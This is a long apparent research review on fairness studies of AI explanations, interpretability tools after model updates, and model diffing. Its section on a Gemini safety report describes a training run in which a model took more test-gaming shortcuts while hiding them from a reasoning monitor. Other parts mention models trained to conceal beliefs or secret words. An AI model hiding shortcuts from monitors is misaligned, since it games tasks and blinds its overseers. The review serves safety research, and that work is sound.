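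The researchers recruited 369 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research, and kept the 350 who failed no more than one attention check. Each participant judged whether ten applicants would repay on time, with the model's prediction on screen. For 206 of them, a bar chart also showed how far each input had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The researchers measured the fairness of people's decisions by

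parity = (share of women accepted) / (share of men accepted)

The model's own parity was 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that American regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign of discrimination. Some of the people who had seen universities also got a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

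| What the researchers added | Noticing unfairness: gender shown | Noticing unfairness: university shown | Parity: gender shown | Parity: university shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | More | No clear change | Fell | Fell |
| Disclosures, without explanations | No clear change | More, with the university chart | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclosures, with explanations | No clear change | More | No clear change | Rose |
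| Both, compared with neither | More | More | No clear change | No clear change |

Explanations helped people notice the bias only when the model used gender openly. Whether or not it did, explanations made people's decisions less fair, because participants accepted fewer women. Measured accuracy rose, but the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment data, so agreeing with a biased prediction often counted as correct.

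A proxy is harder to recognise because the reader has to supply a fact that the explanation leaves out. Someone who sees a long red bar beside "Bryn Mawr College" has to know that it is a women's college and think of gender, which nothing on the screen mentions. Several participants accepted a more innocent interpretation of the bar, that the college is not very good. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but could not tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

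The university chart showed which colleges were women's colleges. When people saw the chart without explanations, it made them more likely to call the model unfair but did not change their decisions, perhaps because they could not tell which predictions to overrule. People who also had explanations could see where the model had penalised a women's college, and they accepted more women. But some forgot which colleges were which, and one participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

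People who had both explanations and disclosures made decisions no fairer than those of people who had neither (last row of the table), so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. The results support disclosing group outcomes to people who will see explanations of single decisions, but they don't support adding the explanations. Goyal and colleagues had no group that judged the second ten applicants without any disclosure, so practice may account for part of the change.

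### Overruling the wrong decisions

An explanation can also reassure readers about a model whose results are just as biased. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) showed 600 people on Prolific 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and people earned a bonus for being right. The AI got six wrong, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

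One group saw only the AI's recommendations. A second group also saw highlights on job-related words that had influenced the AI, such as "research", and a third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as pronouns or "husband". The highlights came from two real models with separate vocabularies. The researchers chose biographies on which both models gave the same answer, so the recommendations were equally biased for every group.

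People who saw gendered words rated the AI as less fair and overruled it more often. They overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job-related words, according to the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the study. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to overrule, and accuracy was about the same in all three groups. Among those who saw gendered words, the gap in error rates for men and women shrank because they classified more women as professors, whether or not that was correct. The gap grew among people who saw job-related words.

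Both effects are a problem for explanations of single decisions. Readers judged the AI by the words on the screen, which did not show how often it was wrong about women. An employer could make reviewers trust a model more by removing the gendered words from it, even if its recommendations stayed just as biased.

Wang, Liang and Yin found in their 2023 conference paper, *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, that explanations could make decisions less fair even when the explanations displayed race openly. They analysed bids from 459 Mechanical Turk workers who acted as travel agents and tried to rent Airbnb homes in New York as cheaply as possible. Some workers had no help, while others saw price predictions from a model with high or low racial bias. Half of those who saw predictions also saw SHAP explanations, shown as coloured highlights on each fact about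 the listing.

For each person, the researchers divided every bid by the client's budget, then subtracted the average for white hosts from the average for Black hosts. On a pair of similar listings, the median difference was 0 without explanations and −0.036 with them (p = 0.032), which is about $7 less for Black hosts on a $200 budget. The high-bias model's explanations clearly showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price, but people who saw explanations still made lower bids to Black hosts.

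The incentives may explain part of this. Participants earned more by bidding just above the lowest price a host would accept, and Black hosts charged less for comparable homes, an average of $135 compared with $162. Participants who noticed that the model used race therefore had a financial reason to accept it. A loan officer whose bonus depends on repayments could have a similar incentive.

### Displays of group outcomes

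If explanations of single decisions do not show how groups fare, the obvious alternative is to display the group results directly. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard called FairAware on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. It displays results for a system that suggests vacancies to 10,000 invented candidates, using four measures:

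- Group balance compares a group's rate of suggestions with the average rate.
- Impact ratio divides a group's rate by that of the most favoured group.
- Consistency is the share of similar candidates who got the same result.
- What-if fairness is the share of candidates whose result would flip if a sensitive attribute changed.

The dashboard combines these into one score for each group, and users can change how much each measure counts.

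Participants chose an attribute, such as age, and tried to name the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 succeeded, 14 gave unclear answers (often "gender" instead of "women"), and 14 were wrong. But participants' median score on a test of how the measures and the combined score work was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People who understood the measures better were no more likely to find the right group. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success in the main analysis, although those who succeeded also tended to be younger.

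The dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst, so a person can find the lowest score without knowing what it means. The result supports using displays of group outcomes to detect bias, but because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show that this dashboard works better than a plain table.

The study gives much less support to using explanations for harder tasks. Another task asked which other attributes might have influenced the bias, and only ten people used the page designed to answer it. That page shows correlations between attributes, which don't establish a cause even when read correctly. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Their confidence was only weakly related to their test scores (a correlation of 0.26) and more strongly related to how familiar they already felt with fairness measures (0.51). A company that chose its most confident reviewers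 to set the weights could easily choose the wrong people.

Unlike FairAware's users, who assessed a system but did not make decisions with it, the 48 participants in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) decided whether to grant parole. They were Americans without legal training, half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. Each person made decisions without AI help, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart showed the size and direction of the overall bias and how much each input contributed to it.

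| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in parole denials by race, in points | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. Overall accuracy did not change, and the small fall in agreement with the AI was not significant (p = 0.305), so there is no clear evidence that people relied on the AI less. The share of candidates denied parole who had in fact reoffended rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with the chart. That measure is unstable for anyone who denies parole only two or three times.

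The narrower gaps are probably mostly an artefact of the study's design. The researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, so random mistakes could not cancel out. Random gaps also shrink as people make more decisions. By chance alone, someone who was right 60% of the time for both races would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Chance would therefore produce a fall of about 13 points, most of the 15.5-point decline in the accuracy gap. The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the number of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

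The charts also displayed random numbers, because the researchers had no real model to explain. They made the AI's recommendations correct exactly half the time, whether the chart showed high or low bias. Participants could not have used the chart to identify bad advice, so at most the experiment tests whether a warning about bias makes people more careful. That test would need equal numbers of decisions in each condition.

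### Paid volunteers, short tasks and fixed models

Nearly all the participants in these studies were paid volunteers without relevant expertise, and their answers did not affect anyone's loan, job or parole. The main exception on expertise was the group of human resources employees in the FairAware study, who did about as well as the job seekers. Professionals might know more about proxies (a university recruiter would probably recognise a women's college, for example), but they might have less time for each case. Sessions typically lasted about 15 minutes to an hour. FairAware's users spent an average of 17 minutes on the main tasks, and several said they needed longer to understand the measures.

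Developers still release explanation tools without testing them on readers. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that flags hiring decisions that changed because of a protected attribute and explains why. The method finds biased decisions far better than simply flagging members of a disadvantaged group, but the paper leaves for future work a study of whether the explanations change reviewers' decisions. Because the method reports counterfactual results, the findings of Dodge and colleagues give some reason to expect that reviewers would at least notice the bias.

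None of these experiments updated a model while people were using it. Wang, Liang and Yin came closest when they took the AI away after ten bids and had participants make ten more alone. The racial differences between the groups disappeared, so they had not carried the model's bias into their own decisions. But ten bids may be too few to form a habit, and people notice more easily when a model is withdrawn than when it is retrained. If Goyal and colleagues had retrained their model between the two sets of applicants, people who had just learned to watch for women's colleges might have kept correcting for a penalty that no longer existed.

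## Whether explanations stay valid when a model's weights change

Researchers who study a network's activations face a similar risk of relying on outdated knowledge. They build a probe, a direction or a sparse autoencoder for one set of weights. After an update, the tool still produces a result for every input, whether or not it describes the updated network.

The lender could avoid this by rebuilding its tools in June. A new probe for race would take little work if the lender had recent applications labelled by race. A new sparse autoencoder would take much more, because the lender would have to train it on a large sample of activations and then work out what its thousands of features mean. If the weights changed every night, the lender would need to know how soon the old tools went out of date and whether a quick adjustment could repair them.

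### Models that train on their own output

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, measured how quickly sparse autoencoders go out of date when a language model trains on text it produced itself. They used two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In each of five generations, the model produced about 5 million tokens of text and then trained on them once, with no human-written text added. The retrained model produced the text for the next generation.

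Any further training changes a model, even on ordinary text, so the researchers also trained a control. It started from the same weights and used the same settings and amount of text, but each generation trained on a new part of a large collection of real documents. Any difference between the two fifth-generation models should therefore come from the source of the text rather than the extra training.

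The models that trained on their own output got worse at predicting real text. By the fifth generation, their perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

The researchers then tested two kinds of sparse autoencoder. The frozen autoencoder came from the original model and stayed unchanged. Each adapted autoencoder started as a copy of the frozen one and was trained further on the activations of the generation it had to describe. For both kinds, the researchers measured how accurately the autoencoder reconstructed the activations and how many features it needed.

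On Pythia, the frozen autoencoders got steadily worse compared with the control in all three sizes and all three designs that the researchers tried, and the largest autoencoder degraded most. On Gemma, the damage increased with depth, from slight at layer 5 to moderate at layer 12 and large at layer 19. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with the form of the text, which changes little when a model writes its own training data, while later layers deal more with meaning. They did not test this. If it is right, the autoencoders go out of date fastest in the layers where an investigator would probably look for a concept such as race.

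Adapting the autoencoders closed most of the reconstruction gap on Pythia and nearly all of it on Gemma, even at layer 19. The activations could still be represented by a small number of active features, but the original features no longer fitted them well.

### What an outdated tool costs

Gupte and colleagues explain the damage with a simplified autoencoder that keeps some directions in the activations and discards the rest. The smallest example has two dimensions and keeps one direction.

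Suppose that after an update, the activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along a perpendicular axis, for a total of 5. The best tool keeps the first axis and loses everything along the second, so its average squared error is 1.

Now suppose the old tool keeps a direction at an angle θ to the best one. The variance it keeps is

4cos²θ + sin²θ

and its error is whatever remains of the total:

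5 − (4cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 + 3sin²θ

The last step replaces cos²θ with 1 − sin²θ. Even the best tool has an error of 1, and using an outdated one adds 3sin²θ. At 30 degrees, sin²θ is 0.25, so the error rises from 1 to 1.75. At 90 degrees, the outdated tool keeps the wrong axis altogether and the error is 4.

The old tool's error grows slowly at first. A turn of 6 degrees adds only about 0.03, but five such turns in the same direction total 30 degrees and add 0.75, far more than the 0.16 expected from adding up their separate effects. A lender that compared each nightly update only with the previous night's model could conclude that every update was harmless, even as a tool built in March became badly outdated.

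The error can also increase when a tool is not outdated. If the two variances doubled to 8 and 2 and the axes stayed where they were, the old tool's error would double from 1 to 2, but no other single direction would do better. To check whether a tool is outdated, researchers have to adapt it and see whether the error falls. It did fall in the experiments, which is why Gupte and colleagues attribute most of the damage to outdated autoencoders.

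The 3 in the formula is the difference between the two variances. When a tool keeps many directions, let S be the sum of sin²θ over all the angles between the old and new directions. The loss is at least S times the gap between the smallest variance worth keeping and the largest one discarded, and at most S times the gap between the largest and smallest variances overall. In two dimensions, both gaps equal 3. Real sparse autoencoders are not linear, so the formula shows how the loss can arise but does not predict its size.

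### Accurate reconstruction, scattered features

Gupte and colleagues used 35 classification tasks to check whether single features still matched single concepts. The tasks included identifying a news story's topic and identifying a person's profession from a biography. For each task, they trained one classifier on all the features and others on only the one, two or five most relevant.

In Pythia, the classifiers that used every feature did about as well as the control. Classifiers limited to a few features got worse over the generations, especially those that used only one, and adapting the autoencoder did not solve the problem. The information was still present, but it had spread over more features.

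A rotation shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose an autoencoder has two unrelated features of equal variance, z₁ and z₂, and only z₁ carries information about gender. After an update, the adapted autoencoder uses two new features that lie at 45 degrees to the old ones:

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The new pair reconstructs the activations exactly as well as the old pair. Anyone who has both new features can recover the gender feature, since z₁ = (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2. But a reviewer who examines them one at a time will find that each mixes gender with something else, and switching off z₁′ removes only half of the gender signal.

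Another test resembles the task of removing a bias. In one version, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it relies on gender as well as profession. The researchers switch off the autoencoder features most closely linked to gender, then test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. By the fifth generation, this repair usually worked less well in Pythia than in the control, and adapting the autoencoder did not reliably help. Gemma showed similar damage in later generations. Adaptation reduced this damage but did not always remove it. An auditor who checked only the reconstruction error after an update could therefore approve an autoencoder that had become worse at removing gender.

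The scattering of features may not be a general rule. In Gemma, adaptation largely repaired the classifiers that used only a few features. Another test checked whether switching off one category's features left other categories unaffected, and it found no consistent damage in either model. The researchers also trained each line of models only once, so the difference between Pythia and Gemma could be partly chance. Training only on a model's own output is also harsher than usual practice, and a system that mixed in real text might drift more slowly.

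### Carrying a tool into a different model

Simpler tools can survive a bigger change than five generations of training. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved three tools between 11 language models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model can pass a tool to ten others, which makes 110 ordered pairs. The tools were:

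- A refusal direction, which makes a model decline harmless requests when someone adds it to the activations.
- A correctness direction, which scores the candidate answers to a multiple-choice question.
- A sentiment probe, which separates positive reviews from negative ones.

To move a tool, the researchers gave the same prompts to both models and recorded their activations. They fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first model's, then passed the tool through the map. The prompts needed no labels. The researchers compared the result with a tool built inside the second model from labelled examples:

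recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of model's own tool − effect of no tool)

For example, if a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 80% of them with its own direction and 40% with the carried one, recovery is 50%. The table shows the average recovery with three maps. ARC is a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

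| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and relevant prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

A figure above 100% means the carried tool had slightly more effect than the model's own, and a negative figure means it was worse than no tool. For refusal, the relevant prompts were harmful and harmless requests, and 16 of each were enough. The refusal figures cover 100 pairs because one of the models refused too few harmful requests to be a useful destination. Adding unlabelled reviews raised the sentiment probe's accuracy from 81.7% to 89.6%, about the same as the accuracy of probes built inside the second model (89.5%).

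These effects were specific to the tools, since random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. This comparison matters because earlier results were mixed. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behaviour changed behaviour when transferred between model families, but random directions changed it about as much.

Carrying a tool from one model to another is most useful when labels are scarce. Carrying the refusal direction saved no work, because the researchers could build one inside the second model from the same 32 requests and get 97% of the full effect. But when they built a correctness direction for ARC without labels, it did worse than no tool, while the carried one recovered 88%. A lender that recorded applicants' race in March and then stopped might be in a similar position. It could run the same applications through the March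 and June networks, fit a map between them and carry its race probe across without new race labels, although the researchers did not test a tool for race.

### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the differences in the table to coverage, meaning how much the prompts used to fit the map vary in the directions the tool depends on. If the lender fitted its map on applicants from a single postcode, it could not learn from that data how the June network represents postcode, so a postcode tool would not work after the move.

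A map fitted on many prompts about the right subject can still recover little of an effect. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the ARC effect. The correctness direction works on a question followed by a possible answer, but the ordinary prompts contained only questions.

The mathematics comes from the method used to fit the map, ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ to discourage large coefficients. Take a direction in which the first model's activations vary by a total of s across the prompts, where s is a sum of squares. In the simplest case, the map carries a fraction

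s / (s + λ)

of a tool that lies along that direction. If s is nine times λ, 90% of the tool gets through. If the prompts never vary in that direction, s is zero and nothing gets through. The coverage score c is the general version of this fraction, with 1 meaning full coverage. Calculating it requires no labels from the second model.

When the two models' activations have a linear relationship on the relevant prompts, the score limits the expected error:

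sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

θ is the angle between the carried tool and the second model's own tool, and κ is a number of at least 1 that depends on the pair of models. For refusal, adding the relevant prompts raised c from 0.88 to 0.995, which would reduce the largest possible angle from 28 degrees to 6 if κ were at its minimum of 1. In the experiments, refusal tools with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

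Coverage also explains why some earlier researchers concluded that maps between models do not work across subjects. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on one subject and tested it on another, it predicted the activations worse than a constant guess in 90% of the combinations. A single map fitted on all nine subjects worked about as well as nine specialised ones. But with the same map, coverage could not predict which pairs of models would do better, because it does not measure κ. An investigator can therefore use coverage to check whether the prompts are adequate, but not whether two particular models match.

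### Separate models and successive updates

The results from Gupte and colleagues and from Armstrong and colleagues are compatible. The frozen autoencoders were not adjusted after the model changed, whereas each transferred tool got a new map for the model it was moved to. Both studies suggest that an old tool needs some adjustment, and that adjusting it can take much less work than starting again.

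Successive versions of one model should usually be easier to connect than models from different companies, because each version starts from the previous one's weights. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred tools between instruction-tuned models and four base models, which have not had instruction tuning. With relevant prompts, recovery was 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC. These results are encouraging for ordinary updates, but they are only indirect evidence about a system that keeps retraining itself.

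One reason is that the researchers tested refusal and correctness only on models where the model's own tool worked, since the recovery formula would otherwise make little sense. They therefore knew the carried tool had something to find, which an investigator may not know after a self-update. If the June network no longer used race, a carried probe might still detect race in the activations, and the lender could wrongly conclude that the old bias remained.

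Armstrong and colleagues tested only directions and a linear probe, and say that sparse autoencoder features, the ones that became scattered in Pythia, may need a different kind of map. Each transfer in their study was also a single step, while a system could drift through hundreds of small updates.

Like a counterfactual test, a tool carried over from the old version of a model covers only what somebody already thought to look for. Model diffing compares the internals of the two versions directly, with the aim of finding other changes.

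Carrying a tool over from one version of a model to the next also requires access to the internals of both, but a company that rents out a model may withdraw the old version when it releases the new one.

### Self-explanations that follow a change

Someone without access to the weights can still ask the model to explain itself. That explanation could be out of date even though the current weights produce it, because a model that learned to explain its decisions before an update could go on describing its old behaviour afterwards.

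Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether this happens, mainly using the language model Qwen3-8B. In their simplest task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: A", then says how its answer would change without the hint. They determined the correct explanation with a counterfactual test, running the question with and without the hint.

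They collected these explanations from the original model and trained it to reproduce them. Training on explanations also changes how a model answers, so they added a second term to the loss:

loss = error in explanations + λ × change in answers

Here λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing its answers. Some answers changed anyway. The model had never received corrected explanations for these, so it could either repeat the outdated explanation or describe its new behavior.

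The model usually described its current behaviour, giving the new explanation 79% of the time when the old and new ones disagreed. It did so 82% of the time in a task where it judged people's conduct in stories told in the first or third person, and 63% of the time in a task about whether it would refuse a request if the user's stated role were different. Without the second term in the loss, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

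The explanations also changed when other training changed the model's behaviour. The researchers taught the model answers to invented nonsense questions that contained hints, but gave it no explanations for them. It correctly explained its behaviour on these questions 90.5% of the time, while a version that had not learned the nonsense answers predicted that behaviour only at chance level. In another test, they added training conversations that make a model warmer and more sycophantic, and the explanations changed along with the answers.

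A likely reason is that the model learns to produce its explanations with some of the same internal computation that produces its answers. When the researchers copied activations from one question into another, the effects on the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second term.

Old explanations remain useful for training only if enough of them are still correct. The researchers varied the share of training explanations that matched the model's current behaviour and used wrong explanations for the rest. The model still learned to explain itself when 70% matched, but at 60% its explanations described both its old and its new behaviour poorly.

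The 70% threshold may not apply elsewhere. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues used explanations entirely from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of the questions. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Consistent errors from a similar model may do less harm than random ones. Another experiment, with different learning rates, went against the researchers' idea that agreement is what matters, so other factors are probably involved.

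For someone looking for bias, the practical benefit is small. Each question named the feature to remove, so a counterfactual test could have answered it directly. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one kind of feature. The explanation training ran alongside the other training, so a system that stopped explanation training but kept updating itself might lose the ability to answer such questions.

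### When training changes only the account

Training can also make a model's account differ from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to that model's safety. In the work behind it, as mentioned earlier, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's stated reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

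Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the report gives three changes over the course of training:

- Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%.
- Characteristics of the solutions that suggest a shortcut increased by 26%.
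- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% increase, 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left out would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts.

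The penalty probably made the model mention shortcuts less often. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. This evidence comes from a small run, and a larger model or a weaker penalty might give different figures.

In response to this risk, Google avoids training directly against its monitors of stated reasoning or using their results as a training signal, according to a passage of the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The blogger adds that monitoring is getting harder anyway, and that indirect pressure may be one reason.

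When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the relevant information has to appear somewhere in the text, which offers some protection. But *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the newsletter of Google DeepMind's alignment team (gdmalignment, 2026), points out that this does not guarantee that people can understand it. Many biased decisions would not get even this protection, because a model can make them without writing out its reasoning, for example when it marks down an applicant because of her postcode.

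Google's result concerns reasoning written before an answer, while the result from Guo and colleagues concerns replies to a question about behaviour. The training also rewarded different things. Guo and colleagues rewarded explanations that had been true of the model's behaviour and mostly still were. Google penalised mentions of a shortcut, and a model can avoid that penalty by using the shortcut without mentioning it.

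A self-modifying system could create the same pressure without any accident if it kept whichever new version triggered the fewest warnings from a monitor that reads its reasoning. This would favour versions that took fewer shortcuts, but also versions that merely stopped mentioning them.

Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. If the lender used a language model, it could likewise repeat its tests for unverbalized bias after each update. If the reasoning did not mention postcode in a growing share of the decisions that postcode had changed, the lender would know to stop relying on the stated reasons, even if the number of affected applicants stayed the same.

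## Comparing two versions of a model to find what changed

Programmers usually review an update with a tool called diff, which lists the lines that changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who reviews 50 changed lines instead of a million. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks, in the hope that a change will be easier to explain than a whole model.

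In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) should have limited effects because it usually takes far less computing than the original training. Earlier studies suggest that it mostly adjusts abilities the model already has, although Minder and colleagues say the evidence is not conclusive.

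Nobody can read a list of changed weights the way they can read changes to code, so researchers run both versions of a model on the same text and compare their activations or outputs.

### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method is subtraction. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and several other colleagues did it like this:

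1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the old version's activations from the new version's, and average the result over all the samples. This gives one average difference, δ, for each of the five positions.
3. Translate δ into words. One way is to insert it into the model's activations during a prompt made of repeated words, then see which words the model predicts next.
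4. Add a multiple of δ to the new version's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and see which subjects come up.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to each sample and leaves what the training added to all of them. One model was trained on documents containing false claims about baking cakes, and its δ translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

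They tried this on 33 test models, which they made or borrowed from other researchers. Twenty had learned false facts, six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six were hiding a secret word. The last had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. An agent running on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and higher scores required details.

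| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both versions | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the subtraction | None | 82% | 24% |
| Results of the subtraction | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The subtraction helped far more than extra questions did, but the agent still usually found only the subject of the training and few of the details. The lender, for example, might learn that an update was related to neighbourhoods but not which applicants it affected.

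The researchers think δ is a sign of overfitting. Each model's fine-tuning documents were all about one subject, so the model could improve its predictions by always representing that subject. To test this, they replaced the new version's activations along δ with the old version's and left the rest unchanged. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

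### Subtracting the output scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, get similar information without looking at the activations. They use the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token:

Δ(y) = ℓ_new(y) − ℓ_old(y)

Here ℓ_new(y) and ℓ_old(y) are the two versions' scores for token y after the same text. The method records the 100 tokens with the largest Δ at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 text samples, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded.

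One test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about AI reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The model had then been trained to conceal these beliefs. On ordinary web text, "chocolate" was among the 100 most strongly raised tokens at 12.5% of positions. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be among them at 0.1% of positions.

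The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, but Kocher and colleagues matched the words to beliefs they already knew about. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have to guess what the model believed about it and then test the guess. The list also depended on the text the researchers used. Words for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish, rose to the top only with text in several languages.

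In a separate test on the cake model, Kocher and colleagues compared their method with subtracting activations. Their method found more relevant words and helped an agent make better guesses, whether the model was trained only on cake documents or on those documents mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text.

### One set of features for two versions

A single average difference can mix several changes together. A crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can describe two models at once, is meant to separate them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and called their first comparisons of models very preliminary.

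Let a be the old version's activations on some text and b the new version's activations on the same text. From a and b together, the crosscoder calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature i, and most of these strengths are zero. It then reconstructs both sets of activations from the same strengths. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

â = Σ fᵢoᵢ

b̂ = Σ fᵢnᵢ

where oᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i in the old version and nᵢ is its direction in the new one. Training minimises the average of

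‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖oᵢ‖ + ‖nᵢ‖)

The double bars stand for length. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the third is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

rᵢ = ‖nᵢ‖ / (‖oᵢ‖ + ‖nᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means both versions use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means only the new version uses it, so a person looking for the effects of an update would start with those features.

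### Missed features and false alarms

The standard crosscoder tends to overlook features that only one version of the model uses, which matter most for finding what changed. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) traces the problem to competition for a limited number of features. Suppose that a feature reduces the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty in each version that uses it. A shared feature then brings a net gain of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while a feature that only one version uses brings a gain of 2. When there are fewer features available than concepts to represent, training therefore favors the shared ones.

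An exclusive feature has to account for more of the model's activity to be included, so it ends up representing several unrelated things at once. In small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got more readable results by reserving some features for both versions and reducing the penalty on them, so that the remaining features could describe differences.

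The standard crosscoder also raises false alarms. Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look new. Suppose that a feature has strength 1 and the old version contains the concept with a strength of 0.2. The crosscoder picks the length d of the old direction that minimises

(0.2 − d)² + λd

The best length for the feature's direction in the old version is 0.2 − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, that length is zero, and the feature appears to be absent from the old version. If the new version contains the same concept with a strength of 1, its direction there has a length of 0.8, so r is 1. This value suggests that the update created the concept, when it only made an existing one stronger.

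The other false alarm arises because the crosscoder's sparsity penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate features, one for each version. The crosscoder may therefore describe a single concept twice, as something the old version lost and something the new version gained.

Minder and colleagues compared the original Gemma 2 2B with the version tuned for chat. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, but most of them failed a check for these two errors. A crosscoder that replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features largely avoided both. Its chat-exclusive features included one each for harmful requests, requests based on stereotypes and false statements by the user.

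The researchers then added the exclusive features to the old version's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat version. For the first few words of an answer, the most exclusive half of the features closed 50% of the gap in predictions between the two versions, while the least exclusive half closed 6%. The features therefore help explain how chat tuning changed the model. Over whole answers, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

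### Delta-Crosscoder

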